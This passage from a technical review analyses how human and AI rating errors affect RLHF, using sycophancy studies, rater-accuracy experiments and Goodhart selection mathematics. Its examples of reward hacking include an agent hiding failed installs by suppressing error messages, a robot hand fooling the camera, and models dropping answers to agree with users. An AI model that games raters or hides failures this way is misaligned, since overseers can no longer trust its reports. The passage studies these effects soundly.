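This holds whether or not fluency and accuracy are correlated. The correlation between X and V is positive if answers vary more in fluency than in accuracy, and negative if they vary more in accuracy. Modern chatbots almost always write fluently. Even in Hosking and colleagues' 2023 sample, crowdworkers found fluency errors in fewer than 1% of texts, while the researchers later found factual errors in a fifth of the answers written without a tone instruction. If accuracy has four times the variance of fluency and the two are independent, the correlation is −0.6, regardless of the strength of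 the halo.

Hosking and colleagues also found that crowdworkers who had just checked an answer for specific errors gave overall scores that depended more on those errors than did the scores of people asked only for an overall score. So b depends partly on the rating form, which developers can change without replacing the raters.

### Markers that readers ignored

Some surface features that mislead AI judges appear to have no effect on people. Xu and colleagues added short markers to answers without changing the answers' wording. The markers were a note that most earlier reviewers had found the answer unhelpful, a note that no human had reviewed it, a note that its author was a known extremist, and "citation needed" after its claims. The researchers also made a flattering version of each marker.

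The unflattering markers lowered the scores given by one AI judge, Llama-3.1-8B, by 0.57 to 1.56 points on a 10-point scale from 1 to 10. The note about earlier reviewers caused the largest drop. Three computer science graduates then compared marked and unmarked answers, 250 pairs for each of the four kinds of marker. Their average ratings for factual consistency, logic, completeness and overall quality were all between 2.96 and 3.04, where 3 means equally good.

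For these people and these markers, b is close to zero, so there is no error to relate to true value. That counts against the claim that any cue will bias human ratings. But the graduates saw both versions of the answer side by side and could tell that only the note had changed, while the AI judge saw one version at a time. An annotator who sees only the marked answer, or compares it with a different answer, can't isolate the note in this way.

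This difference in design may explain why expectations affected Morabito and colleagues' participants, who each saw one description of one model. Xu and colleagues' closest marker to that experiment is a label attributing an answer to GPT-4 or the much older GPT-2, but they did not test it on people. They also had only three raters, too few to show much about how much raters in general differ.

Developers who replace human raters with AI judges may therefore introduce errors that people would not make. The size of these errors also varies with the type of question. The note about earlier reviewers lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by 2.46 points on a set of common-sense questions but by 1.03 on biomedical ones. If a model answers one kind of question better than the other, a marker spread evenly across its answers still produces an error related to their true value.

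### When a surface feature stops being an honest signal

Rewarding a surface feature can make ratings more accurate. Suppose the base model sounds more confident when it knows more. A rater can then judge an answer's true value, V, from an impression of its substance, S = V + N, and from how confident it sounds, F = V + E, where N and E are errors. If V, N and E are independent and each has variance 1, ratings based on S alone have a correlation of 0.71 with V, and ratings based on S + F have a correlation of 0.82. A calibrated rater would give the two signals equal weight.

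Now suppose the developer trains the model to sound confident in a way unrelated to what it knows, so that confidence varies as much as before but no longer depends on V. The same rater's correlation with true value falls to 0.50, and the rater would do better to ignore confidence. If the developer instead trains the model to sound equally confident in every answer, F adds a constant and the correlation returns to 0.71. The rater loses a useful signal but isn't misled about which answers are better.

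Hosking and colleagues produced a small version of this change with hidden one-sentence instructions, which changed the tone of answers with no sign of a gain in accuracy. Across the answers, assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, though the researchers could not tell whether assertive answers were better or only seemed so. At the same quality score, Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command, which had no such training.

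Agreement with the user can change from a good sign to a bad one in the same way. Suppose users answer 30% of a set of hard questions correctly, the model independently answers 70% correctly, and the two never make the same mistake. Every answer that agrees with the user is then correct, so a bonus for agreement goes only to correct answers, and rating error rises with true value.

If the model learns to switch to the user's answer in half the cases where the two differ, its accuracy falls to 50%. The user's answer then matches 51% of the model's correct answers and 70% of its wrong ones. Raters still give the same bonus for agreement, but wrong answers now receive it more often than correct ones.

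In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, at stages from the base model to the released product. Base models rarely dropped an answer when a user objected to it, but every version with further training sometimes did. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the trained models gave up answers they held firmly as often as ones they held loosely. A rater who sees such a model switch to the user's view therefore learns little about how strong the case for its first answer was.

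## What happens when the rater cannot see or check everything?

Rating errors can arise even when an answer's style doesn't sway the rater. OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI agents by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which clip came closer to the goal. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes one agent that had to grasp an object with a simulated robot hand. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. This placement raised the rating U but lowered the true value V, because a hand in front of an object can't be holding it.

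The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge without changing what the raters liked. Samples from the base distribution would have shown little sign of the error, because the agent began by moving at random, and a randomly moving hand would rarely stop at just the right spot in front of the camera.

### Ratings based on part of what happened

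*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) formally models such cases. The rater sees only some of what an AI does, such as a log of its commands, and has beliefs about what else might have happened. The rater judges each piece of work by its expected value under those beliefs, then chooses between two pieces as in the Bradley–Terry model. If what happened fully determines what the rater sees, a reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons learns this expected value, up to a constant. We can treat the expected value as U. The random rating noise has averaged out, so X is all systematic error.

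The overestimation error of a piece of work is X if X is positive, and zero otherwise. The underestimation error is −X if X is negative, and zero otherwise.

In one of their examples, an agent has to install drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, a software toolkit that needs them. Installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns 10, while a failed attempt at CUDA loses 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and we can set the extra penalty for hiding a failure at 1 point. If only the drivers appear in the log, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure. Suppose the rater considers the two equally likely.

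| What the agent did | What the log contains | V | U | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped after the drivers | Drivers installed | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| Failed to install CUDA and hid it | Drivers installed | −5 | −2 | +3 |
| Failed to install CUDA openly | Drivers installed, CUDA failed | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| Installed CUDA | Both installed | 11 | 11 | 0 |

If attempts to install CUDA succeed half the time, an agent that leaves error messages visible averages 3.5 in both true value and rating. An agent that suppresses them averages 3 in true value but 4.5 in rating, so training on ratings favours suppression. Lang and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulation. With these numbers, training stops favouring suppression only when a rater who sees a log with no mention of CUDA is more than 83% sure that the agent hid a failure.

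The relationship between the error X and the true value V across outputs depends on the base distribution. Suppose the base model stops after installing the drivers a quarter of the time, attempts to install CUDA with visible errors a quarter of the time, and attempts it with suppressed errors half the time. Half of the ambiguous logs then conceal a failure, so the rater's beliefs are correct and the error averages zero. The correlation between error and true value is still −0.31, because the rater is calibrated but has incomplete evidence.

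After training, the agent suppresses errors every time, so every ambiguous log comes from a failure. The rater still gives those logs −2. The rating error is now 0 for successes and +3 for failures, so it averages +1.5 and has a correlation of −1 with true value.

Lang and colleagues note that a rater who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would have zero average error under any policy. Once suppression became universal, this rater would lower the rating of an ambiguous log to −5, and training would favour visible errors again.

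### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Suppose one policy has the highest true value, another has the highest average rating, and neither has both. Lang and colleagues prove that the highest-rated policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Deceptive inflation means that raters, on average, overestimate the policy more than the truly best one and rate it higher, as with the suppressed error messages. Overjustification means that raters, on average, underestimate the policy less than the truly best one, but its true value is also lower because the agent gives up some of that value to make a better impression.

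Switching from the truly best policy to the highest-rated one raises average U and lowers average V, so it raises average X. Average X equals average overestimation minus average underestimation, so average overestimation must rise or average underestimation must fall.

The installation task leads to overjustification if attempts to install CUDA succeed only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that an ambiguous log conceals a failure. The best policy is to stop after installing the drivers, which has a true value of 1 but is rated −4.4 because it leaves an ambiguous log. Attempting CUDA with visible errors averages −2.5 in both true value and rating, and even a visible failure is rated −4. Training therefore favours attempting CUDA, although the attempt usually fails.

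Emmons, one of the paper's authors, illustrates both behaviours in an interview by Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, using the example of a child whose parents have asked him to clean the house. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Overjustification is carrying the broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents, who are trying to watch television, see him working. Emmons adds that the definition of deceptive inflation doesn't require the agent to understand the rater's beliefs, because an agent can learn the behaviour by trial and error.

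Developers could try to correct for what the rater can't see. Lang and colleagues tested a method that treats the rater's beliefs as known, on four simulated cases where ordinary training had picked a wrong policy. The method found the best policy in three cases, though they consider one of those successes luck. It failed in the fourth, the CUDA example with even odds. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so developers can't learn from the rater's comparisons whether people value the two differently.

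### Easy outputs get checked and hard ones get guesses

A rater who can see everything may still lack the time or knowledge to check it. Suppose a rater manages to check a share c of outputs and rates those correctly, but gives the rest m, the average true value of the base model's outputs. Among outputs with true value V, the average error is then

(1 − c)(m − V).

Suppose a rater can check 90% of easy outputs but only 20% of hard ones, and gives the rest an average rating. An easy output 3 points better than average is then underrated by 0.3 points on average, and an equally good hard one by 2.4. Stretching the rating scale could correct the ratings of either kind on average, but not both, because they need different amounts of stretching.

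Raters' guesses can also vary widely instead of staying near the average. Suppose the errors for every output are normal with mean zero, and their standard deviation is 0.5 for easy outputs and 2 for hard ones. If easy and hard outputs have the same distribution of true value V, the error is independent of V even though it depends on difficulty.

But models usually do worse on hard tasks. Suppose half the outputs come from easy tasks and half from hard ones, and that true value is normally distributed within each group, with a mean of 7 for easy tasks, a mean of 5 for hard tasks, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The standard deviation of the error is then about 0.8 among outputs with a true value of 7 and 1.9 among outputs with a true value of 5. The error is unbiased but not independent of true value, which can change how well selection works.

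### How often raters are right

Researchers can give raters tasks with known answers to measure how their accuracy varies. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 people to use online research to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Single ratings matched the reference label, "accurate" or "inaccurate", 75.1% of the time. Majority votes, based on an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, matched it 80.6% of the time. Voting removed some random noise, but many of the remaining mistakes are probably systematic.

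An AI system with a search tool also rated the sentences. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. On the other sentences, the human majority was right about 82% of the time. The AI's confidence is only a rough guide to which sentences people find hard, so sorting them by human difficulty might show a larger gap in human accuracy.

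In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions with reference answers. Some questions were factual, while others asked, for example, whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The most common answer among three raters was correct 62.5% of the time, close to the 65.3% accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet model. But the raters' most common answer was correct on about 76% of the questions Sonnet got right and only 36.7% of those it got wrong.

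If every question had two options and a committee approved Sonnet's answer whenever it matched their own, they would approve 63% of Sonnet's wrong answers and reject 24% of its correct ones. Counting approval as 1 and rejection as 0, the average error would be +0.63 for wrong answers and −0.24 for correct ones. With more options, the committee would approve fewer wrong answers, because they and Sonnet could choose different wrong options.

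The test itself also produces some of the overlap in mistakes. Shi and colleagues allowed datasets in which up to 10% of the reference answers might be wrong. When a reference answer is wrong, raters and a model that give the right answer both count as mistaken. They also chose datasets where AI models did poorly, so raters may be more accurate on ordinary tasks. Accuracy varied widely even within this collection, and committees were right 89.7% of the time on detailed unsafe plans.

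Help from an AI can make raters' error depend more on true value. In one setup, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order, each with a short rationale. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but it rose by 7.3 points on questions that Sonnet got right and fell to 20.6% on questions that it got wrong. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish cause and effect.

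The kind of help raters get also affects their accuracy. Jain and colleagues found that raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its explanation, confidence and verdict. Showing only search results and quoted evidence improved accuracy on the sentences where the AI was unsure. Like the white lines around the robot hand, evidence gives raters more information without telling them what to conclude. The benefit disappeared as raters gained practice, so the size of the error can change over time even when the outputs stay the same.

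### Time and expertise

The time per rating varies widely. According to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of human work, or less than four seconds each. Jain and colleagues' raters averaged 25 sentences an hour, or about 2.4 minutes each.

Evidence from patent offices suggests that time pressure can make reviewers more lenient as well as less consistent. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which is about reviewing AI output, cites research on promotions that reduce the time patent examiners get for each application. After these promotions, examiners search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less often valid. Promotion may change more than an examiner's hours, so time pressure may not explain the whole effect. But if time pressure leads raters to approve work they can't check, they overrate bad outputs and leave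 the ratings of good ones unchanged.

Giving raters more time doesn't always help. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people judged long answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4, knowing that it was usually but not always right. After researching the claims online, they became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. A better model makes trust more reasonable on average, but a rater who trusts it without checking still overrates its mistakes.

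Experts also miss errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors among an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and had experts review the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If approval again counts as 1, their average error was +0.56 for wrong ratings and −0.10 for correct ones.

Human graders of AI-written mathematical proofs did much better. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) reproduces results from the Open Proof Corpus in which their accuracy was 90.4%. A grader can check a proof line by line, whereas rating a teaching video depends partly on judgement. The two studies also used different people and measures of accuracy, so comparing them doesn't show how much expertise itself contributes.

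Experts hardly agree on the quality of some outputs. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) asked experts to rate the overall quality of AI-written research plans, and their intraclass correlation was negative. This measure of agreement is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when they agree no better than chance. The result suggests a lot of random noise, but the correlation would also be low if the plans were all about equally good. Without known answers, we can't tell whether the experts' average judgement was also wrong.

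### Slips, defaults and missing pages

A rater can judge an output correctly and still submit the wrong rating. The table shows how some recording faults change the ratings of a rater who would otherwise give each output its true value on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Fault | Recorded rating | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Presses a neighbouring key | V + 1 or V − 1 | +1 or −1 |
| Presses a key at random | R, from 0 to 10 | R − V |
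| Leaves the form at its default of 5 | 5 | 5 − V |
| Types an extra zero | 10V | 9V |
| Falls for a trick and types a million | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 − V |

When a rater presses a neighbouring key by mistake, the error is independent of the true value if the slip is equally likely at every true value, except at the ends of the scale, where there is a key on only one side. When a rater presses a key at random, the error depends on the true value, because random ratings pull the average towards the middle of the scale. If 5% of ratings are random and those average 5, they lower the average rating of outputs worth 9 by 0.2 points and raise that of outputs worth 1 by 0.2. This doesn't change the order of the average ratings.

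Random slips in pairwise comparisons have a similar effect. They make fitted scores understate large differences much more than small ones, and more data doesn't remove this error. Suppose a tenth of all picks are random. On the Bradley–Terry scale, an answer 5 points better than another should win 99.3% of the time, but with the random picks it wins 94.4%. A gap fitted only to picks between these two answers would be 2.8 points, and no true gap would give more than 2.9. A true gap of 1 point would shrink only to 0.89.

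A default can also favour one kind of output over another. When Jain and colleagues' raters tied, the analysis recorded the sentence as inaccurate. That rule underrates accurate sentences and causes no error on inaccurate ones. Shi and colleagues tested a second arrangement, in which an AI split each question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about, which came to 96% of the parts on a dataset of questions about culture. A rater who leaves one of these answers unchanged makes a mistake only when the AI is wrong.

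Truncated transcripts hide part of the work from the rater, as a badly placed camera does. Suppose an agent's work has three parts that contribute independently and equally to its true value, but the rating form shows only the first. If the rater assumes the other two are average, the error has a correlation of −0.82 with true value. Shortening the scale wouldn't prevent this, because all of these ratings can lie within the permitted range.

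A form that accepts only numbers from 0 to 10 prevents the last two faults in the table. Suppose one output in 10,000 tricks the rater into typing a million, as in Kwa's example. On a form that accepts any number, those outputs raise the average rating by about 100 points. On the 0-to-10 form, a trick can add at most 10 points to any rating, so the same share of outputs raises the average by no more than 0.001.

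On the unlimited form, the error from such a trick could be almost exactly independent of true value, because the difference between an output worth 0 and one worth 10 is tiny next to a million. This requires good and bad outputs to contain the trick equally often, which they might not if the trick replaces useful work, as the robot hand's position replaced a grasp. On the limited form, the trick adds at most 10 − V, so it raises the ratings of the worst outputs most, even if it is equally common in good and bad outputs. An AI with access to the software that stores ratings could also change them without tricking the rater.

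## What changes when error and value are dependent?

An error that averages zero for every output can still make selecting outputs by rating less effective. In the earlier example of easy and hard tasks, the rater's errors are four times as spread out on hard tasks, where the model also does worse. The average true value of all outputs is 6. Outputs rated at least 8 have an average true value of 7.5, but those rated at least 10 average only 6.9, and those rated at least 12 average 6.5.

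Outputs from hard tasks make up a third of the outputs rated at least 8 and nearly all of those rated at least 12. This is because the rater's errors vary more on hard tasks, even though the rater doesn't overrate those outputs on average. If the errors on both kinds of task had the same normal distribution, average true value would keep rising with the minimum rating.

### Unbiased error with a varying spread

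In Theorem 6, Kwa and colleagues show that expected true value grows without limit when errors are independent and very light-tailed. They use a more extreme case to show that this result does not extend to every unbiased error. The true value V is standard normal, and the error X is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 if V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. They state that E[V | U ≥ t], where U = V + X, tends to 0 as the cut-off t grows, but the limit is 1.

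To see why, take an answer with a true value v between −1 and 1. It reaches the cut-off if its error is at least t − v. For large t, the probability of this is roughly proportional to

e^(−(t − v)²/8) = e^(−t²/8) · e^(tv/4) · e^(−v²/8).

The first factor is the same for every answer, and the last changes little between −1 and 1. The middle factor rises more steeply with v as t grows, so the answers that pass concentrate just below v = 1. Answers worth more than 1 have no error, so they pass only if V reaches t. At t = 6, among the answers that pass, those worth between −1 and 1 outnumber those worth more than 1 by more than a million to one.

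| Cut-off t | E[V given U ≥ t], varying spread | E[V given U ≥ t], independent error with variance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 1.34 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 4.05 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 20.0 |

A limit of 0 would be correct if the errors were heavy-tailed when V is between −1 and 1. Being one point closer to the cut-off would then hardly change the chance of reaching it, so V would keep its symmetrical distribution on that interval and average zero.

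The example still serves its purpose after the correction, because the gain from selection is still capped, whereas with an independent error it would grow without limit. For a developer, the dip in expected true value matters more than the limit. Expected true value peaks at about 0.74 near t = 1, falls to 0.31 near t = 3.5, and does not return to 0.74 until t is about 18, a rating that fewer than one answer in 10¹⁸ would get.

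Training with a KL penalty runs into the same cap. A formula from Gans shows how the best policy changes the distribution of V when error and value are dependent. In the notation used here, a penalty of weight β multiplies the density of V at v by e^(v/β) and by

m(v) = E[e^(X/β) | V = v],

and then rescales. If the error is independent of V, m(v) is the same everywhere and cancels. In the varying-spread example it is e^(2/β²) between −1 and 1 and only 1 elsewhere, so the policy favours the answers that the rater judges badly. With β = 0.5, true value averages 0.49, compared with 2 for an independent error. As β falls to zero it approaches 1.

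### Correlated normal errors

Majka and El-Mhamdi study the case where V and X are jointly normal and correlated. Let both have mean 0, with variances a for V and b for X, and let c be their covariance. Then

E[V | U = u] = u · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the slope is −0.25. An answer rated 4 then has an average true value of −1 and an average error of +5. Because the slope is negative, stricter selection for high ratings lowers the average true value without limit.

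But a + c is the covariance between the rating U and the true value V, so the slope can be negative only if ratings and true values are already negatively correlated in the base distribution. In this example their correlation is −0.35, and a developer who established the true values of about a hundred ordinary answers would probably notice that the better ones tended to get lower ratings. If V and X are jointly normal and ratings correlate positively with true value among ordinary answers, selecting for higher ratings can't lower the expected true value.

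Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that selection raises V without limit, provided Var(V) > Var(X), or a > b. This condition excludes every harmful case, because the covariance c can't be lower than −√(ab), which is above −a when b < a, so a + c must be positive. It also excludes many harmless cases, such as an independent error with four times the variance of V. Their appendix restates the result without the condition. The formula still holds in that case, but V may not rise.

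They also report that a negative covariance raises the expected true value above a given cut-off and a positive one lowers it. That is correct when Var(V) > Var(X), but the comparison changes if the developer picks the best of a fixed number of answers. The table uses a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| Covariance of X and V | Average V of an answer rated 3 | Average V of the top-rated of 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
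| −0.2 | 2.82 | 2.18 |
| 0 | 2.40 | 2.24 |
| +0.2 | 2.18 | 2.34 |

A negative covariance between error and value narrows the spread of ratings, so a rating of 3 is rarer and suggests a better answer. It also makes the noise larger relative to the remaining differences between ratings, so the ranking is less accurate. Best-of-n sampling depends only on the ranking, so here it works better when the rater is more generous to better answers.

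Majka and El-Mhamdi claim in their abstract that when value and error are both light-tailed, dependence does not change the nature of Goodhart's effect. The varying-spread example is a counterexample if the claim is meant to cover all light-tailed pairs. Its value and error both have light tails, yet expected true value never exceeds 1, so the effect is "weak" by their definition, not "benign". Their proof covers only jointly normal pairs, in which the covariance captures all the dependence. Such pairs can't represent a rater who is accurate about some answers and erratic about others.

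### The same heavy tail with different dependence

Dependence can change the outcome even more when errors are heavy-tailed. Let V be exponential with mean 1, and let the error X have the power-law tail P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x above 1. Both distributions are the same throughout the table, and only which answers get which errors changes.

| How error depends on value | E[V given U ≥ t] as t grows |
|---|---|
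| The worst answers get the largest errors | Falls to 0 |
| Independent | Returns to 1 |
| X = e^(V/3) | Grows without limit |

The first row is an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi. An answer with true value v has an error above x with probability e^(−v(x³ − 1)), so large errors are common only among nearly worthless answers. Multiplying this probability by the density of V, e^(−v), and integrating over v gives ∫ e^(−vx³) dv = 1/x³, the required tail. The same calculation shows that answers with errors above x have an average true value of 1/x³. Strict selection therefore drives expected true value towards zero, the lowest possible value, which could not happen if the error were independent.

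This example also counts against Thomas's suggestion that selection might keep working if the error were light-tailed at each true value. For every positive true value v, the error's tail, e^(−v(x³ − 1)), is lighter than any exponential. The heavy tail appears only when answers with different true values are pooled.

In the third row, better answers get larger errors. The error has the required tail because e^(V/3) exceeds x when V exceeds 3 ln x, which happens with probability 1/x³. The rating always rises with true value, so this rater ranks answers perfectly even though the errors can be very large.

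Majka and El-Mhamdi add that, with their kind of dependence, expected true value falls toward zero faster as the cut-off rises when the error's tail is lighter. If the error X satisfies P(X > x) = 1/x^k, the expected true value above a high cut-off t is about 1/t^k, which is smaller for larger k. At lower cut-offs, a larger k can instead give a higher expected true value. At t = 10, the average is 0.14 for k = 2 but 1.13 for k = 3, because large errors are rare enough with k = 3 that answers with high true value still raise the average. At t = 20, the average is 0.0025 for k = 2 and 0.0010 for k = 3.

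A fixed cut-off also selects fewer answers when the tail is lighter. The fraction of answers above a very high cut-off t is about 1/t^k, so the average true value of the selected answers is roughly equal to the fraction selected, whatever k is. For example, if the cut-off selects the top one in a million answers, their average true value is about a millionth for both k = 2 and k = 3.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* treats the relative thickness of the tails as the main influence on the outcome. It argues that the strong form of Goodhart's law is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because errors can grow along the many dimensions that a measure doesn't constrain. But the three rows above have identical tails, and their outcomes range from a total loss to perfect selection. Whether optimisation leaves a system worse than it started therefore also depends on which outputs get the large errors.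 In some settings, these may well be the worse outputs. For example, an agent that puts its effort into fooling the rater has less left for the task.

### A rare output with the highest rating

A single rare output can do similar damage even if every rating lies between 0 and 1. Gans gives an example with three possible outputs, where V is the probability that an output is acceptable. The rating is 0.6V + 0.4s, where s is a feature that raters reward but that is unrelated to acceptability.

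| Output | Base probability | True value V | Feature s | Rating U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

In the base distribution, true value averages 0.743 and its correlation with the rating is 0.88. But C has the highest rating and the lowest true value, so a developer who optimises hard enough gets C every time, and the average true value falls to 0.4.

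Milder optimisation helps. The top-rated of four samples has an average true value of 0.84, because it is usually A, but the top-rated of 100 averages 0.47, because 100 samples usually include at least one C. Under a KL penalty, expected true value rises as β decreases, peaks at about 0.86 when β is near 0.035, and falls below its starting level once β is less than about 0.008.

This reversal cannot happen in the correlated normal model. One slope relates expected true value to every rating, so a developer can tell from ordinary outputs whether selecting for higher ratings will raise or lower true value. Gans's example illustrates, on a small scale, the objection that ratings fail in domains unlike the ones where they worked. A developer who looked only at A and B would find that the rating ranked them correctly.

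### What a correlation can guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) study what can be guaranteed when only the correlation, r, between rating and true value is known, and nothing else is known about the error. They measure r on the behaviour of a reference policy, such as the base model. They say that reward hacking occurs when optimising the rating produces a policy with lower true value than the reference policy. To prevent it, they penalise the chi-squared divergence between the two policies. This divergence, χ², is the average of (L − 1)² over the reference policy's outputs, where L is an output's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy.

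Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build on this work and derive a lower bound on true value. Measure U and V in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. Then, for any policy π that produces only outputs the reference policy could also produce,

E_π[V] ≥ r · E_π[U] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E_π[U]²).

The bound follows from writing V = rU + √(1 − r²) · W, where W has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with U. The new policy changes the average of W by the covariance between L and W. The part of L that is proportional to U has variance E_π[U]² and contributes nothing to this covariance. The rest of L has variance χ² − E_π[U]². Since a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, the average of W changes by at most √(χ² − E_π[U]²). The bound holds when the variances are finite, even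 if the error is biased or depends on the true value.

In Gans's example, a policy that always produces C has χ² = 49 and an average rating 1.25 standard deviations above the start. The bound allows true value to fall by at most 2.19 standard deviations, or 0.343, and it falls by exactly that much, from 0.743 to 0.4. With only three outputs, W has one possible pattern apart from its sign, and here it has the sign that lowers true value. With more outputs, the actual loss can be much smaller than the bound allows.

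Keeping a fraction α of outputs gives χ² = 1/α − 1. If ratings are normally distributed, the bound gives the minimum correlation that guarantees selection doesn't lower expected true value.

| Outputs kept | Correlation needed for the guarantee |
|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.81 |
| Top 1% | 0.963 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.994 |

Ratings with independent error need no such minimum, because that error can never push expected true value below its starting level. The table therefore shows how much more accurate ratings must be when a developer can't rule out the worst kind of dependence.

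Limiting the chi-squared divergence (χ²) also prevents a policy from getting a high average rating while keeping its KL divergence close to zero. In the earlier example, where ratings had the tail 1/x³, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats has a χ² of about 100,000, and the one with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats has a χ² of about 100 million.

A developer has to know r to use the bound, but a sample can easily miss the outputs that matter. In Gans's example, 50 samples from the base model have a 36% chance of containing no C. Such a sample would almost certainly consist of both A and B. The estimated correlation would then be exactly 1, and the bound would imply that no amount of optimisation could do harm.

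Liu and colleagues train agents to do as well as possible under the least favourable true reward that has the assumed correlation with the rating. In five test environments, their agents had higher worst-case returns than agents trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty. This is partly to be expected, because their method optimises the worst case. They also report higher average returns and less variation over a wide range of correlations, which is better evidence that the method would help if the developer's estimate of r were wrong.

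### Errors that speed up training

Some errors that depend on true value help training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy gradient methods, the usual way of training language models on ratings. These methods adjust the model step by step to raise its average rating. In the simplest version of their setting, the model has a separate score for each output and turns the scores into probabilities. An output's score grows at a rate of

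(its current probability) × (its rating − the current average rating).

Training can therefore raise the score of a common, fairly good output faster than that of a rare, excellent one. Suppose the best output is worth 1 and has a probability of 0.1%, a fairly good one is worth 0.8 and has a probability of 10%, and all the others are worth −1. With perfect ratings, the fairly good output's score at first grows 89 times as fast as the best one's. Once the model produces the fairly good output nearly every time, the average rating is close to 0.8, and training barely changes the model.

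If the rater mistakenly gives the mediocre output a −1, training moves directly toward the best output. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. If p is the initial probability of the best output, they show that training takes at least on the order of p^(−14/13) with correct ratings and at most on the order of 1/p with the error. The relative saving these bounds guarantee is their ratio, p^(−1/13), which is only 2.9 when p is one in a million, ignoring constants.

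Whether such an error helps depends on how the developer optimises. If the developer instead reaches the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.5, correct ratings of the same three kinds of output give an average true value of 0.45, and rating the mediocre output −1 lowers this to −0.73. The best output is too rare for this policy to produce it often, so with correct ratings most of the value came from the mediocre output. The joint distribution of V and X is the same under both ways of optimising, so it can't by itself determine whether the error helps.

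The same stalling does harm when raters give a bad output a middling rating. Even if the best output still has the highest rating, the model may keep producing the bad one for a long time.

Shang and colleagues also identify errors that make little difference. An output rated below the model's initial average usually loses probability, so its exact rating hardly matters unless it is actually one of the best outputs. Errors on very improbable outputs also have little effect, because an output's influence on training is proportional to its probability. But their guarantee for these outputs requires the initial probability to be exponentially small in the length of training, so it offers little protection in long training runs.

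In Gans's example, stalling could protect the developer. Output A's score initially grows about 19 times as fast as output C's, so policy gradient training would move towards A, which is worth 0.9. It might stay there for a long time before moving to C, which is rated slightly higher. The limit of 0.4 applies to the policy with the highest rating, which training may not reach.

Shang and colleagues tested whether their theory helps choose a reward model. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each and used another reward model in place of true value. The standard measure of a reward model is how often it ranks a better answer above a worse one. They changed this measure so that a wrong ranking doesn't count if the worse answers all score below the language model's average. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true value better, but the correlation stayed below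 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable answers did not consistently help, although errors on them are harmless according to the theory.

They also trained a model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow two instructions in the same response. One instruction, for example, was to start with a verb. If only a response that follows both has any true value, then giving half marks for following one is an error that overrates a worthless response. When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, half marks could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only complete success could teach it both. When it initially followed the two about equally often, either scheme tended to work. In some exceptions, one instruction was much harder at the start, yet half marks quickly taught the model both and rewarding only complete success failed.

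## Do models trained on ratings behave as independent error predicts?

Selecting for high ratings makes rating error and true value negatively correlated even if they began independent, and the effect can be large. A negative correlation in experiments on trained models therefore does not by itself show that the two were dependent before selection.

Let V and X be independent standard normal variables, and keep only answers with U ≥ 2. Write D = V − X, so that V = (U + D)/2 and X = (U − D)/2. Before selection, U and D are uncorrelated and jointly normal, so they are independent, and each has variance 2. Selecting on U leaves the variance of D at 2 but shrinks the variance of U to a smaller number, s. Among the selected answers,

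Cov(V, X) = (s − 2)/4 and Var(V) = Var(X) = (s + 2)/4,

so the correlation is (s − 2)/(s + 2). The cut-off lies √2 standard deviations above the mean, and the part of a normal distribution beyond that point has 15.7% of the original variance. That gives s = 0.31 and a correlation of −0.73. Yet the selected answers are worth 1.32 on average, compared with 0 before selection. As the cut-off rises, the correlation approaches −1, because among answers with the same rating u the error is exactly u − V.

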